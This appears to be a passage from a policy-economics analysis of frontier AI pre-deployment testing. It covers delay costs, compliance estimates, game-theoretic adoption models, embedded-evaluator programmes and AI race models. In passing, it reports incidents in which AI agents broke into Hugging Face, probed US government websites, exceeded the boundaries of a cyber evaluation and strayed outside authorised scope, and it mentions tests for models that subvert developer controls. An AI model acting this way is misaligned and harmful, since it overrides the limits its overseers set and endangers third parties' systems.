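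The comparison probably exaggerates the commercial loss. Not all customers switch suppliers when a new model tops an index, and a company that has built its software around one model may keep using it for months. But a developer that attracts customers mainly by offering the best available model could lose much of its advantage in 30 days.

Lost revenue is also larger than lost profit, because the developer avoids part of the cost of serving customers if it can use the chips for something else while it waits. At the 70% margin that Forlini cites for OpenAI, $0.8 billion of lost sales would reduce profit by just under $0.6 billion.

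### When every rival has to wait

A 30-day wait costs a developer less if every developer faces it. The rival that would have overtaken the model after 49 days also launches 30 days late, so the model still leads for 49 days. In the illustration, sales start and end 30 days later, and the loss falls from $800 million towards $80 million because the developer no longer loses revenue to rivals that did not wait.

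The wait would put the developer one month behind its old schedule, and the lag would not grow with each new model. If the company used to launch in January and July, it would launch in February and August, and each model would still sell for six months. The lag matters most when revenue is growing fast, because each increase in sales arrives a month late.

A delay still costs a developer money when its rivals are delayed too. Customers who would have paid for an ability that no existing model has start spending later, and chips bought for the launch may sit idle. The law may also not cover some rivals, such as a foreign company that serves the same customers or a developer just below the threshold. The delayed developer would lose sales to these rivals to the extent that customers can switch to them.

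### Idle chips and the scale of investment

The Hugging Face investigation offers a way to value idle chips. Forlini reports that OpenAI used 3 million GPU-hours on it (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). Three outside experts valued that time at $4 million to $15 million, or roughly $1.30 to $5 per GPU-hour, depending on the type of chip.

If a developer reserves 100,000 chips to serve a new model and all of them sit idle for 30 days, it loses 72 million GPU-hours, worth about $100 million to $360 million. If it puts half the chips to equally valuable use, the loss halves. Adding the full amount to the lost revenue would count some of the loss twice, because the chips would have generated that revenue.

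Besides running older models or training the next one, a developer can use chips that would otherwise sit idle during the delay for research, or rent them out. Similarly, Forlini notes that OpenAI may have taken the computing for the investigation from its existing research budget instead of paying extra. These uses reduce the cost of the delay but don't eliminate it, because customers may pay less for an older model, and research that was a low priority before the delay is probably worth less than the launch.

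Idle capacity is a sensitive matter because so much money is at stake. Tom's Hardware, in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), added up the four companies' capital spending plans after their first-quarter results. The total of $725 billion is 77% more than the previous year's $410 billion and comes to nearly $2 billion a day. Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026).

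These sums do not measure the cost of a testing mandate. Much of the capacity serves cloud customers and products that would not be subject to frontier testing, and a review would delay a single model rather than a whole data centre. The money already spent on buildings and chips is largely sunk, so it matters only through the income developers would lose from a delay.

### Failing the test

The Future Society's memo is unusual in allowing for failure. It assumes that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a 10% chance of failing its first external evaluation, that the chance rises to 90% at 10²⁶, and that every model passes the second time. For the largest model, the expected cost of the second evaluation is about €194,000.

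This covers the examiner and the staff who help, but not repairs or delay, and the delay could matter much more. The memo gives the largest models a three-month evaluation, so with a 90% chance of a second one, the average wait would be 5.7 months even if repairs took no time. If none of this overlapped with development, a model worth $10 billion a year would have almost $4.8 billion of revenue postponed. The probabilities are assumptions, and a developer facing such odds would surely test earlier and more often on its own. Still, the memo calls compliance costs "negligible" without counting delay, the largest cost its own assumptions imply.

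Repair costs vary too much for a single estimate. Some faults need only a better filter on the model's answers, while others may require months of new training. Each week of repair costs a large firm more than a small one because it delays more revenue, even if the repair itself costs the same.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The lost revenue is not known. No testing law forced the decision, so a mandate that caught the same fault would have added little to the cost. Delay and repair count as costs of a mandate only if the developer would otherwise have avoided them.

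### New procedures and the 17% figure

A developer also has to change its routines. It may need to keep records that an examiner can follow, finish its safety report before launch day, and freeze a version of the model for testing while its engineers work on the next. Much of this is a one-off cost. The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain.

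A developer can spread most of that cost across its products. The Future Society, which borrowed the €330,000 figure, counts the full amount for each model, so its estimate is too high for every model after a developer's first.

The often repeated claim that regulation adds 17% to the cost of AI comes from the same Commission study. It estimated compliance costs of €29,277 for a product that costs €170,000 to develop, or 17% of the development cost. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) still gives "up to 17%" as the cost of complying with the EU AI Act, and uses the figure to argue for automating compliance. It cites Laurer and colleagues (2021) for the figure. Moritz Laurer also co-wrote the Commission study.

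The €29,277 covers work on training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy, but not certification by an outside examiner, which would cost another €16,800 to €23,000, or 10% to 14% of the development cost. The study covered "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that assesses students, not frontier models. It also did not try to measure revenue lost when a product is delayed.

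The 17% figure became popular through a misreading. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* announced a Center for Data Innovation report that predicted AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS, the think tank that led the Commission study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that the report had apparently applied the 17% to all AI spending. The study had assumed that only a tenth of AI systems would fall under the rules. Even for these, the full 17% applied only to a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. The study also projected that existing good practice and experience would lower its estimates by about 36% by 2025, which would bring the 17% down to 11%.

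The percentage does not hold for frontier models. Seventeen per cent of a €2 billion investment would be €340 million, about 240 times what The Future Society calculated for a model of that size. Such a model costs ten thousand times as much as a piece of school software, but the time needed to write its documentation does not grow in proportion.

The CEPS point about existing practice does apply here. TNW reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing power to monitor its own systems. If that is right, a law requiring close monitoring would add little to OpenAI's costs but could be a heavy burden for a developer that monitors much less.

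Testing could also begin earlier, which would change developers' procedures more but might shorten the wait before release. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that outside tests should take place during training, because a misaligned model can do harm inside the company before its release. The developer might then learn of a fault in time to fix it within the original schedule. But it would have to admit outsiders to its training process for months, which would add to its security burden.

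### The pauses of 2026

Developers have recently accepted delays without any testing law. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Path to Astra* (2026), published by OpenAI, describes a two-week pause and a longer hold on the company's largest planned run. The hold ended on 28 August. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models again in September, after its agents had probed US government websites.

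Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise, for several weeks. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. Testing can itself cause delays, because testing a model's hacking skills requires an environment from which the model cannot reach real targets, and building one takes time.

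The best-documented cost of these events is the $4 million to $15 million of computing that OpenAI used to investigate the attack. That is many times the cost of METR's outside inquiry, but it was a cost of responding to an incident, not of waiting. An OpenAI engineer said that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", but nobody has published an estimate of what the slower research cost. It is not known how many chips stood idle during the pauses, how long the pauses delayed later models or how many customers went elsewhere.

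OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after its largest run resumed, so the August pause did not keep a new model off the market for long. This is only weak evidence that a 30-day review would be affordable, because a review holds back a finished model that could already be earning money, while a pause in training delays a future one. OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful, since it was preparing to go public and investors were watching how it handled the attack. A developer that had no such incident would see less benefit in waiting.

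## When firms adopt a standard together

Developers can fail to adopt a testing standard even when all of them would be better off adopting it together. Each may be willing to test if its rivals do, but none wants to be the only one paying for it. A two-firm game shows how high the adjustment cost can go before this happens.

### A game with two developers

Two identical developers each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to adopt a testing standard or keep their present practice. If neither adopts, each gets 0. A firm that adopts pays an adjustment cost *k*. If both adopt, each also receives a benefit *v*, perhaps because customers spend more when they can compare test results. A firm that adopts alone pays *k* and loses a further *l*, because its rival launches sooner and takes some of its customers. The rival gains *g*.

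| | Rival adopts | Rival keeps present practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm adopts** | *v* − *k* | −*l* − *k* |
| **Firm keeps present practice** | *g* | 0 |

Let *v* = 10, *l* = 3 and *g* = 2, in any unit of money, so that only the adjustment cost, *k*, varies. Non-adoption is stable at any adjustment cost, because a firm's payoff would fall from 0 to −3 − *k* if it adopted alone. Joint adoption is stable if neither firm gains by dropping out, which requires 10 − *k* to be at least 2. So when *k* is below 8, the firms are in a coordination game with two stable outcomes.

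Both firms prefer joint adoption in that range, but it is also the riskier choice. Suppose a firm has no idea what its rival will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely. Adopting then brings it on average

½(10 − *k*) + ½(−3 − *k*) = 3.5 − *k*,

and keeping its present practice brings ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. Adopting is better only if *k* is below 2.5. The stable outcome that a player would choose under this even-odds assumption is the *risk-dominant outcome*. In general, joint adoption is risk-dominant when *k* is less than (*v* − *l* − *g*)/2.

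| Adjustment cost | What the firms face |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5 | Both outcomes are stable, and joint adoption is risk-dominant |
| 2.5 to 8 | Both outcomes are stable, but non-adoption is the safer choice |
| 8 to 10 | Both would gain from joint adoption, but each would do better still by dropping out |
| Above 10 | Adoption does not pay the firms, even together |

A firm that knows something about its rival can do better than assume even odds. It should adopt if it thinks the chance of its rival adopting is above (*k* + 3)/11. This threshold is 36% when *k* is 1, 73% when *k* is 5 and 91% when *k* is 7. A firm facing a cost of 7 therefore needs to be almost certain that its rival will adopt, although both would gain 3 from adopting together.

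The kind of help that would work also depends on the size of the adjustment cost, *k*. When *k* is between 2.5 and 8, a firm needs only a credible assurance that its rival will adopt, because neither wants to leave once both have joined. Between 8 and 10, an assurance is worthless without enforcement, because each firm gains by defecting. Above 10, the case for testing has to rest on benefits to other people. If *k* is 12, joint adoption costs each firm 2, but it would still be worthwhile if it prevented harm worth 20 to the public.

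A lone adopter's losses affect only the lower limit. If *l* were 0 instead of 3, joint adoption would be risk-dominant up to a cost of 4, but it would still become unstable at 8. A policy that protects the first firm to test can therefore make adoption less risky, but it does not remove the reward for dropping out, which depends on *g*.

### Adopting in turn

Companies rarely decide at the same time. If one developer adopts the standard publicly and cannot easily reverse that decision, the other can see it before making its own.

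When the adjustment cost is 5 and the first firm has adopted, the second gets 5 by following and 2 by not following, so it follows. The first firm can anticipate this, so it expects 5 from adopting and 0 from staying put, and it adopts. Choosing in turn removes the risk that stopped the firms when they chose simultaneously.

Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of sharing a product standard could trap an industry in an inferior one when a better one was available. They found that this cannot happen if all firms have the same preferences and know everything about each other. The last firm to decide will switch if all the others have. The firm before it knows this, so it also switches if the earlier firms have, and the same reasoning applies back to the first firm, which therefore switches.

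*Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the field by Farrell and Klemperer (2006), notes that this reasoning depends on firms trusting long chains of backward induction. With five developers, the first has to be confident about the second's confidence in the third, and so on. Choosing in turn also does not help when costs are between 8 and 10. At a cost of 9, the second firm would get 1 by following and 2 by staying out, so the first firm does not adopt the standard.

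### When each firm knows only its own costs

Developers do not publish what a 30-day wait would cost them. Farrell and Saloner found that incomplete information of this kind can keep an industry from making a change that every firm would welcome, a failure they called *excess inertia*. In their model, the keenest firms switch without waiting for anyone, the most reluctant never switch, and those in between switch only after another firm has. A bandwagon therefore needs a keen firm to start it. If all the firms are in the middle group, each waits for another to go first and none switches.

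The two-developer game can show how often this might occur. Suppose each firm's adjustment cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 10, and only the firm itself knows it. The firms may adopt at once, or wait and see whether the rival has adopted. A rival whose cost is below 8 will always follow, so a firm that starts has an 80% chance of company. On average it gets

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 − *k* = 7.4 − *k*.

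A firm with cost *k* that waits gets 10 − *k* if its rival starts and nothing otherwise. Starting and waiting are equally good at a cost of about 4.9. Firms with lower costs start, firms with costs between 4.9 and 8 adopt only if their rival starts, and firms with higher costs stay out. The chance that both firms fall in the middle range is 31% × 31%, or about one in ten. In those cases neither firm adopts, even though each would have gained at least 2 from joint adoption.

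Farrell and Saloner found that non-binding statements solve this problem when the firms want the same thing. Two firms that both favour the change can tell each other so and then switch. But communication can increase inertia when preferences differ. A keen firm might have switched first and led a reluctant rival to follow. If it hears about the reluctance beforehand, it has more reason to stay where it is.

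Talk is even less reliable in the testing game, because a developer gains when its rival adopts alone. A firm with a cost of 9 will never adopt, but it earns 2 if it persuades its rival to, so it has an incentive to claim that its cost is 6 and that it looks forward to testing. Firms in Farrell and Saloner's model have no such motive to lie, since a firm loses the benefits of compatibility when others adopt without it.

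A binding promise to adopt a standard if the other firm does would remove the risk of adopting it alone. Farrell and Klemperer call such contingent contracts promising in theory but little used. For pre-deployment testing, the firms would also have to agree on what counts as adopting, which is harder to define than buying a particular machine.

### Moving an installed base

So far we have assumed that each firm can switch all at once. In practice, a developer has models in service, release schedules and safety records that follow its current methods, and it may not be able to change them until it trains its next model. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) showed that a gradual transition adds a cost of its own, which falls disproportionately on those who switch early because they are incompatible with everyone who has not yet switched.

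Suppose four developers share one testing method, and each gains 2 a year for every other firm using the same method. Each therefore starts with 6 a year. A better method appears, but only one firm can switch each year. In year one, the first firm is alone on the new method and gets nothing from the others. One more firm joins it each year, until all four have switched in year four. Compared with a steady 6 a year, the first firm loses 6, then 4, then 2, a total of 12. The second and third firms lose 8 each.

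The first firm can avoid its loss of 12 by staying with the old method. It will switch only if the new method is good enough to make up for that loss and it believes the others will follow. If it stays, the second firm faces the same choice, so the firms may never adopt a method that would benefit all four.

The fourth firm also loses 12, half of it in year three, when it is the only one left on the old method. It had no say in this because it could not switch sooner. Farrell and Saloner call such users stranded and point out that the new adopters ignore the harm to these users. An industry can therefore also switch too readily, an error they call *excess momentum*. A testing standard might spread this way if three large developers agreed on a new format for test results and customers stopped accepting the old one. A smaller developer that could not redo its tests until its next model would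 bear a loss that the three had no reason to consider.

Farrell and Saloner also found that announcing a product before it is ready can decide which technology wins, because it gives buyers a reason to wait. The effect on welfare is ambiguous. Similarly, if a developer announced that its next model would come with an outside test, customers might delay signing with an untested rival. That would push the rival towards testing, even if the announced test turned out to be poor.

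### Five firms with unequal costs

Adjustment costs differ between developers, partly because some already do more testing than others. Suppose five firms have costs of 0, 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each firm that adopts the standard gains 2 for every other adopter. A firm that doesn't adopt it gets nothing.

The firm with no adjustment cost loses nothing by adopting the standard, so it adopts. The second firm then gains 2 by joining, which exceeds its cost of 1. The third gains 4 against a cost of 3, the fourth 6 against 5, and the fifth 8 against 7, so all five adopt.

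If the third firm's cost rises from 3 to 5, the costs are 0, 1, 5, 5 and 7. The first two firms adopt as before, but the third stays out because it would gain only 4. The last two then stay out as well, so an increase of 2 in one firm's cost has stopped three firms from adopting. Adoption by all five would still be stable, because each firm would gain 8 from the other four and none has a cost above 7. The five would be better off by 22 in total, compared with 3 when only two adopt.

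The two firms with costs of 5 could restart the process by moving together. Each would then gain 6, and the last firm would follow. If only one of them moves, the result depends on which firm reconsiders next. The other firm with a cost of 5 would now find it worthwhile to join. But the firm that moved is paying 5 for a gain of 4 and may drop out first.

*Building a Sovereign Benchmark* (Dong and Wu, 2026) analyses this kind of adoption in a large population, with government debt as its subject. Banks and other institutions choose whether to maintain the systems required to use a particular government's bonds as a common reference, for example as collateral for loans. The cost of running these systems varies between institutions, and the benefit grows with the share of others that use the same bonds.

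Let *A* be the share of institutions that adopt, and let each adopter receive a benefit of *bA*, where *b* measures the quality of the bonds as a reference. An institution adopts if its cost is below *bA*. If *F*(*x*) is the share of institutions with costs below *x*, an outcome is stable in the sense of a Nash equilibrium when

*A* = *F*(*bA*).

For example, 40% adoption is an equilibrium if the benefit of a network that size covers the costs of exactly 40% of institutions.

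Dong and Wu find that non-adoption is always an equilibrium, because in their model every institution has some cost of adopting and none wants to adopt alone. The same would be true of the five developers if the lowest cost among them were 1 instead of 0. Below a certain quality, non-adoption is the only equilibrium. Above it, there are two more, one with a small network and one with a large network. The small one acts as a *critical mass*. If the network starts below that size, members leave and it collapses, but if it starts above, it grows to the larger size.

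They also analyze where such a population would spend most of its time if its members repeatedly reconsidered and occasionally made the less profitable choice. It would be the outcome with the highest score, which for the five developers is 2 for every pair of adopters, minus the adopters' total cost. With costs of 0, 1, 5, 5 and 7, adoption by all five has ten pairs and scores 20 − 18 = 2, while adoption by the first two scores 2 − 1 = 1. The industry would therefore eventually reach full adoption and mostly stay there. If one of the firms with a cost of 5 had a cost of 7, full adoption would still be stable, but it would score 0 and the industry would spend most of its time with two adopters.

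For their large population, Dong and Wu prove that the quality at which full-scale adoption comes out ahead in this comparison is always higher than the quality at which it becomes possible, but less than twice as high. For two identical firms, the outcome with the higher score is risk-dominant. The long-run comparison probably matters less for frontier developers than the starting point does, because there are only a few of them and their costs and models may change completely before they have reconsidered their testing policy many times.

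Dong and Wu's model also shows why too few firms may adopt even when each knows what the others will do. Suppose the five firms' costs were 0, 1, 5, 5 and 9. The last firm would gain 8 by joining the other four, less than its cost of 9, so it would stay out. But its adoption would also give each of the others 2, or 8 in total, far more than the 1 it would lose. A subsidy could cover that loss, and Dong and Wu show that a temporary one can be enough to carry a network past its critical mass.

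### How far testing fits these models

All these models assume that a firm gains when others adopt the same standard. The gain is obvious for telephones or file formats but less so for safety tests, because a customer who uses one company's AI model gets no direct benefit when another company tests a different one. For safety tests, the shared benefit *v* must therefore come from another source.

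*Mutual recognition* is one possible source. If several governments accepted the same test result, a developer could take one test instead of one for each, and governments would have more reason to accept a standard that most developers already used. There has been some cooperation on testing. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that both companies signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The UK's institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. Sharing results falls well short of accepting them in place of one's own test. Neither institute could delay a release, and governments have little to recognise until they require tests.

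Shared methods could also reduce costs. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, notes that assessors structure their research differently because there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities. Its members also want different things from outside assessments. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often have limited model access, information and time. With a common method, developers could share the cost of building a test, and evaluators would not have to negotiate each arrangement from scratch.

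The saving is small compared with the cost of delay. If five developers shared a hacking test that cost $1 million to build, each would pay $200,000 and save $800,000. That is 1% of the $80 million a developer might lose from a 30-day wait in the earlier illustration, which assumed that the wait only postponed sales. Each new member also adds less to the saving. A second developer cuts the first one's share by $500,000, but a fifth saves each of the other four only $50,000. The five-firm example assumes that every new adopter brings the same benefit, so it would overstate the value of late adopters if cost-sharing were the only gain.

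Developers may also disagree about which method to share, since each would prefer a standard close to its own current practice, which costs it less to adopt. Farrell and Klemperer say that coordination is especially hard when firms prefer different standards. They also describe "excess early power", in which the preferences of early adopters count for more than those of later ones. An incumbent that helps write the first testing standard may therefore avoid much of the adjustment cost and leave it to others.

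The same obstacles exist in research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) treats adopting stricter research norms as a coordination problem in which whoever moves first is at a disadvantage. In its pilot sample of ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one reader judged the papers, and the sample is too small to measure how common such citations are, but the result is consistent with a field in which nobody wants to be the first to adopt stricter norms.

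#### Harm to the whole industry

Developers also share an interest in avoiding incidents that turn the public and legislators against all of them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission investigated the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some of the damage fell only on OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company and cited 80 incidents.

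This benefit is real, but it does not make adoption a coordination game. Suppose one firm's testing prevents harm worth 4 to each of two developers. A firm gains 4 by testing whatever its rival does, so it tests if *k* is below 4. If *k* is 6, each firm would gain 2 if both tested, but 4 if only its rival did. Because firms that don't test also enjoy the benefit, it increases *g* along with *v*, and an assurance that its rival will test gives a firm no extra reason to test.

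How much harm testing prevents is also uncertain. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. More such testing without better containment could cause some of the incidents that the industry wants to avoid. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that results hold outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex. If buyers come to share these doubts, they will pay a smaller premium for a tested model.

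#### What happens to the firm left behind

A more important difference from ordinary standards is that the last firm to adopt can gain by holding out. Someone who keeps an old telephone system after everyone else has switched has nobody to call, whereas a developer that skips testing while its rivals wait can launch first. Its *g* is positive, which lowers the adjustment cost at which joint adoption stops being stable.

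Buyers could reverse this by refusing untested models. Suppose a firm that stayed out would lose 4 instead of gaining 2, because banks and government departments would buy only from its tested rival. With *g* = −4, joint adoption is risk-dominant up to a cost of 5.5 and remains stable up to 14. Testing would then be much more like the standards Farrell and Saloner had in mind.

Developers could also get stuck with testing that costs them more than it earns, although it might still be worthwhile for the public. If *k* were 12, each firm would lose 2 when both tested, but neither would stop, because a firm that stopped alone would lose 4. The outcome of voluntary adoption therefore depends heavily on what buyers require, and a pledge by one developer changes little unless it also changes what buyers or rivals do.

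### The embedded-evaluator pledge

Anthropic pledged to let *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside the company, examine its systems with the same access as an employee. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with the same promise on 12 September 2026.

An embedded evaluator need not delay a release, so its adjustment cost is much lower than a 30-day gate's. That cost is mainly staff time, security precautions and the risk that trade secrets or embarrassing findings will leak. In the two-developer game, joint adoption should therefore be easiest for this kind of standard.

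Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such ties. Anthropic would also pay for the work.

A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October, about a month after the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may question the redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

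OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors, each with a separate agreement.

| Developer and evaluator | Task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
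| Anthropic and SecureBio | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic and Faculty | Evaluate models and try to make them misbehave | Parent company is a business partner of Anthropic |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Check whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Can speak freely only with pre-approved employees |
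| OpenAI and METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such an assessment |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Review the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

#### Whether the companies kept their promises

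Anthropic has largely done what it promised, but for only one evaluator. Reuters describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. Anthropic called all its partnerships except the one with METR early-stage. The results so far are little evidence of how useful the deeper access is, because the reviews METR published on 20 October and 5 November covered two sections of a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August, before METR's staff moved in.

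OpenAI has let outsiders work on unreleased models, which goes further than its ordinary pre-release tests, but it has not given them employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

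In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

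Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but its account of the restrictions draws on announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, thezvi notes.

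OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. The agreements do bar OpenAI from demanding a redaction from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they let Apollo report any refusal by OpenAI to confirm something an employee said.

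#### What the pledge says about following

In the two-developer game, a firm either adopts the standard or doesn't. OpenAI was able to do something in between because there was no standard. Nobody had defined "employee-like access", so Altman could match Anthropic's promise in a day and decide later how much of it to deliver. A firm gets most of any benefit from matching a rival's pledge when it announces the match, but bears most of the burden only when it provides the access.

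*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) simulates firms that choose technologies, some of which join an agreement and then ignore it. An outside institution can spend a limited budget on getting firms to join or on getting them to comply. In one of the two simulated markets, coordination falls towards zero as more of the budget goes on joining. Rewards for compliance also work better than punishments. The distinction between joining and complying applies to a common testing standard too, but the exact results do not, because firms in this model do best by choosing *different* technologies.

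It is also unclear how much OpenAI was responding to Anthropic. The Hugging Face attack had put both companies under pressure, and both signed the White House accord on outside auditors at the end of September, so they may have been reacting to the same pressure rather than one following the other. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under that accord. According to thezvi, the company did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. The timing of that pledge suggests that Anthropic's move mattered, but the agreements OpenAI eventually signed fit the accord's looser terms better than they fit the pledge.

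The next phase will come closer to pre-deployment testing. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions.

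## When competition to release first defeats adoption

In the two-developer game, when the adjustment cost is between 8 and 10, both firms gain if both test, but each gains more by dropping out. Goodwill cannot solve this problem, which economists call a *prisoner's dilemma*.

When the cost is 9, the firm does better by skipping the test whatever its rival does. Skipping brings 2 instead of 1 if the rival tests, and 0 instead of a loss of 12 if it doesn't. Forecasting the rival's choice therefore doesn't help, and neither does a promise from the rival to test, because a firm that believes the promise still gets more by skipping.

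Enforcement helps by changing the payoffs. Suppose a law fines any firm that releases an untested model. Once both firms test, a fine above 1 keeps them testing. But if neither tests, a firm that starts alone loses 12 before counting the fine it avoids, so non-adoption also remains stable until the fine exceeds 12. A fine between 1 and 12 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which a credible assurance that the rival will test is useful again.

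A binding contract can have the same effect as a fine. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) analyse a pledge by AI companies to donate much of any extremely large profits. The pledge takes effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company risks being the only one bound. A testing contract on these terms would leave the two firms choosing between payoffs of 1 each and 0 each. A court would still have to be able to enforce it, and Bova and colleagues note that a company with profits that large might disrupt the legal proceedings.

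Developers also release many models, so if one firm skips a test, its rival may respond by skipping every later one. If testing costs 9, the firm that skips first gains 1 now but loses 1 at each later release. The threat of this response can sustain testing if firms care enough about the future, rivals notice quickly, and no single release decides the race.

Four formal models of AI races make different assumptions on these points. The oldest appeared in the peer-reviewed journal PLOS ONE in 2021. The other three are preprints or working papers from 2026.

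### Safe and unsafe development

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two developers racing for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions or ignores them. Precautions cost *c* and reduce the developer's speed from *s* to 1. The two developers also share an income of *b* per round from intermediate products, in proportion to their speeds.

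| Payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Developer is unsafe** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

The first developer to finish takes the prize, and those who finish together share it. An unsafe developer has probability *p* of losing everything it has earned.

When the prize is much larger than the income along the way, the prize decides the outcome. Suppose *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 50%, and scale the prize so that two safe developers get 1 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, finishes in two-thirds of the time, and has a 50% chance of keeping the prize. Its payoff is 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 per round, and the safe developer gets nothing. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each. Both would therefore prefer that both be safe rather than both unsafe, but each does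 better by being unsafe, whatever the other does.

The risk of disaster determines which game the developers are in:

| Risk of disaster, when *s* = 1.5 | What the developers face |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both do better if both are unsafe |
| 33% to 67% | A prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | A coordination game in which being unsafe is risk-dominant |
| Above 78% | A coordination game in which being safe is risk-dominant |

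Han and colleagues treat the whole range from 33% to 78% as a dilemma. The general range is 1 − 1/*s* to 1 − 1/(3*s*). The developers in their model copy whoever is earning more, and in this range they end up ignoring precautions, although all of them would do better if everyone took precautions.

The result depends on the assumption that an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to the prize. The same assumption makes retaliation useless. A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, because both move at the same speed from then on. Han and colleagues confirm that adding this strategy does not lead to safer outcomes.

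In a model where safe developers can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, but lose some speed themselves, a strong enough punishment makes safe behaviour win throughout the dilemma range. Below that range, punishment only slows innovation.

A testing mandate resembles a punishment imposed by the state instead of by rivals. Forcing both developers to be safe would raise each one's payoff from 0.75 to 1 at a 50% risk, but lower it from 1.2 to 1 at a 20% risk. These payoffs include only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also hurts the public, a mandate can be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

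### Choosing a release date

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) studies two firms that each choose when to release an AI model. The models improve with development time, quickly at first and then more slowly. A better model is worth more to customers and does less harm to the public. The first firm to release gets a fixed share of the market above one half, and the other gets the rest. By waiting, a firm can release a better model, but it earns income later and risks releasing second.

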